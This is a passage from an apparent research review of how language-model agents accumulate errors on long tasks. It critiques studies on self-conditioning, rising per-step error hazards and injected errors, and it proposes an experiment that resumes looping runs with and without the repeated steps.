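A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The falling accuracy therefore reflects new mistakes rather than earlier ones carried forward.

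Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors. The long context therefore lowered their accuracy separately from self-conditioning, which is the drop in accuracy caused by errors in the history.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not self-condition. Reinforcement learning may train a model toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or removing the reasoning from earlier turns may weaken those turns' influence. Simply prompting a model to write out its steps did not remove self-conditioning.

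Showing a model fewer past turns could help in this task because the latest total contained everything it needed. Majority voting at each turn improved Gemma 3 12B's performance only slightly, perhaps because every vote was based on the same flawed history.

This is good evidence that past errors can cause new ones. But these histories contained scattered wrong sums, whereas a looping agent's history contains the same action many times, usually with feedback from the environment. The experiment doesn't show how much that kind of history helps keep an agent stuck.

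### Longer tasks and later errors

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task at several lengths, in 10,664 runs. The independent-error formula fit the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. But in long runs, per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which Mittal interprets as a hazard that rises during a run.

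The two results are compatible, but the second does not establish a rising hazard. The hazard is the chance that a run with no errors so far makes its first error at the next step, while average accuracy also includes every step after that error. Suppose the hazard is 5% at every step, and every step after the first error is also wrong. Over 30 steps, average accuracy falls from 76% in the first third to 27% in the last, even though the hazard is constant.

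Mittal also says that errors behave as absorbing states. Accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. If errors were permanent and all runs were alike, it would have fallen to about 5%. Either agents often returned to correct steps, or the pool combined models that rarely failed with others that failed almost immediately.

Pooling may also explain an apparent inconsistency in Mittal's projections. Mittal gives an average reliability per step of 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. But 0.61^8 is only 2%, and no single per-step reliability can produce both projections. Averaging over models and tasks with very different reliabilities could produce both, because the most reliable combinations would account for nearly all the successes on long tasks.

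One of the tasks offers better evidence of a rising hazard. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, using a tool call to discover each next node. Mittal varied the length of the chain while keeping the type of task the same, a comparison that METR's data do not allow:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
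| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If Qwen2.5-72B were equally likely to fail at every step, its 87% success rate at 8 steps would imply about 76% at 16, but the measured rate was 13%. Judging by the percentages, each rate comes from only about 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The results do not show whether the cause was earlier errors, a longer history or something else about longer chains.

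Mittal found that limiting the context made performance worse on the other three tasks. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 when the model had its full history and by 0.69 when it had only recent turns and a summary of the current state. Differences between the tasks may explain why Sinha and colleagues found a benefit instead. In the running-total task, a shorter context removed old errors without removing anything the model needed. Mittal's tasks included tracking several account balances, where an incomplete or wrong summary could cause errors in later steps. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context, but the shorter context also contained less information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

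*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates different kinds of error within the same run. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 simple records in each of 20 runs. For each record, it had to write the record's number, add two integers and recognise whether the record's code had appeared before.

The model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, and its sums were about as reliable late in the run as early on. But its chance of misjudging whether a code was new rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The increase came from codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps, which could only occur late in the run, and from new codes that the model mistook for old ones. Codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps did not become harder to recognise.

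The hazard therefore rose at least partly because the task became harder. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate still rose from 0.11% to 1.3%, although this comparison is based on only eight errors. A rising hazard alone does not show that errors cause further errors.

Serval also tested whether an error would persist. In each of 20 runs, the experimenter added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier answers. About 20 steps later, the count was still 10 too high in every run. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, every run returned to the right number within two steps.

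The experimenter introduced the wrong count, so task difficulty can't explain it. The error looks absorbing, but the model had to continue from its previous number, so every later count correctly continued a wrong one. Serval's scoring treats all of these counts as errors, while Sinha and colleagues' scoring would treat the later ones as correct. How persistent errors appear therefore depends partly on how researchers define a wrong step.

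A single reminder was less reliable than repeated ones. In another test, Serval placed irrelevant text before every message, which made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. A reminder before each message prevented all of these errors, while neutral text of the same length did not. When the model got only one reminder, after its first error, the count stayed right to the end in only 4 of 15 runs. In another 4 it recovered but later went wrong again, and in 5 it never recovered. The model's wrong answers remained in the context, and the next count often continued from them.

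### An experiment that would isolate loops

None of these experiments tests an agent that is stuck in a loop. The most direct test would resume the same run many times, with and without the record of its loop:

1. Choose a looping run on a task that the agent sometimes solves.
2. Restore the files and programs to their state at a point inside the loop.
3. Resume the run many times with the original context, including every repetition.
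4. Resume it equally often with a context that keeps the first copy of the repeated call and its result but omits the later copies.
5. Compare how often the agent leaves the loop and how often it solves the task, with the same number of steps remaining.

The model, task and environment would be identical, so any systematic difference would come from omitting the repetitions. If the agent stayed stuck equally often with or without the repetitions in its context, they would not be keeping it there, and the loop would more likely be a symptom of a problem the agent could not solve.

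The first copy has to stay because deleting every trace of a call makes an agent more likely to repeat it. A third version could replace the omitted copies with neutral text of the same length, which would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of a long context. Keeping two, five or ten copies would show whether the escape rate falls as a loop continues.

Earlier tests cover parts of this design. Chen and colleagues deleted records of calls but sampled only the agent's next action. In the test where a teacher model continued its student's reasoning, the model changed but the record stayed the same.

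Shen and colleagues showed that resuming the same run many times is practical. They restored a coding agent's environment by rerunning its recorded commands and checking that the results matched, which worked for 70 of 94 runs. Only 21 of their 150 tasks were suitable, because the agent solved most of the others every time or never. They never resumed a run without its original context, so their data do not include the comparison needed to isolate the effect of a loop.

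Their results also show why the test should measure success directly instead of relying on labelled mistakes. They measured the chance of success before and after each of 95 steps that language models had identified as the first mistake in a run. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of those steps, or at 5 of the 10 steps they tested from a human annotator's labels.

Reliably distinguishing a 15% success rate from a 30% one takes about 120 continuations with each context, or 240 in all. This is feasible, since Shen and colleagues ran an average of 331 for each failed run. Testing many loops with fewer continuations each would show more about loops in general.

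*Capable but Unreliable* proposes a related experiment that compares two copies of a run from the three-quarter point. One continues unchanged, and the other returns to the usual path or gets a prompt to do so. This would test whether leaving the path causes failure, but it would not isolate the effect of repetition, because the second copy would also gain information about how to solve the task.
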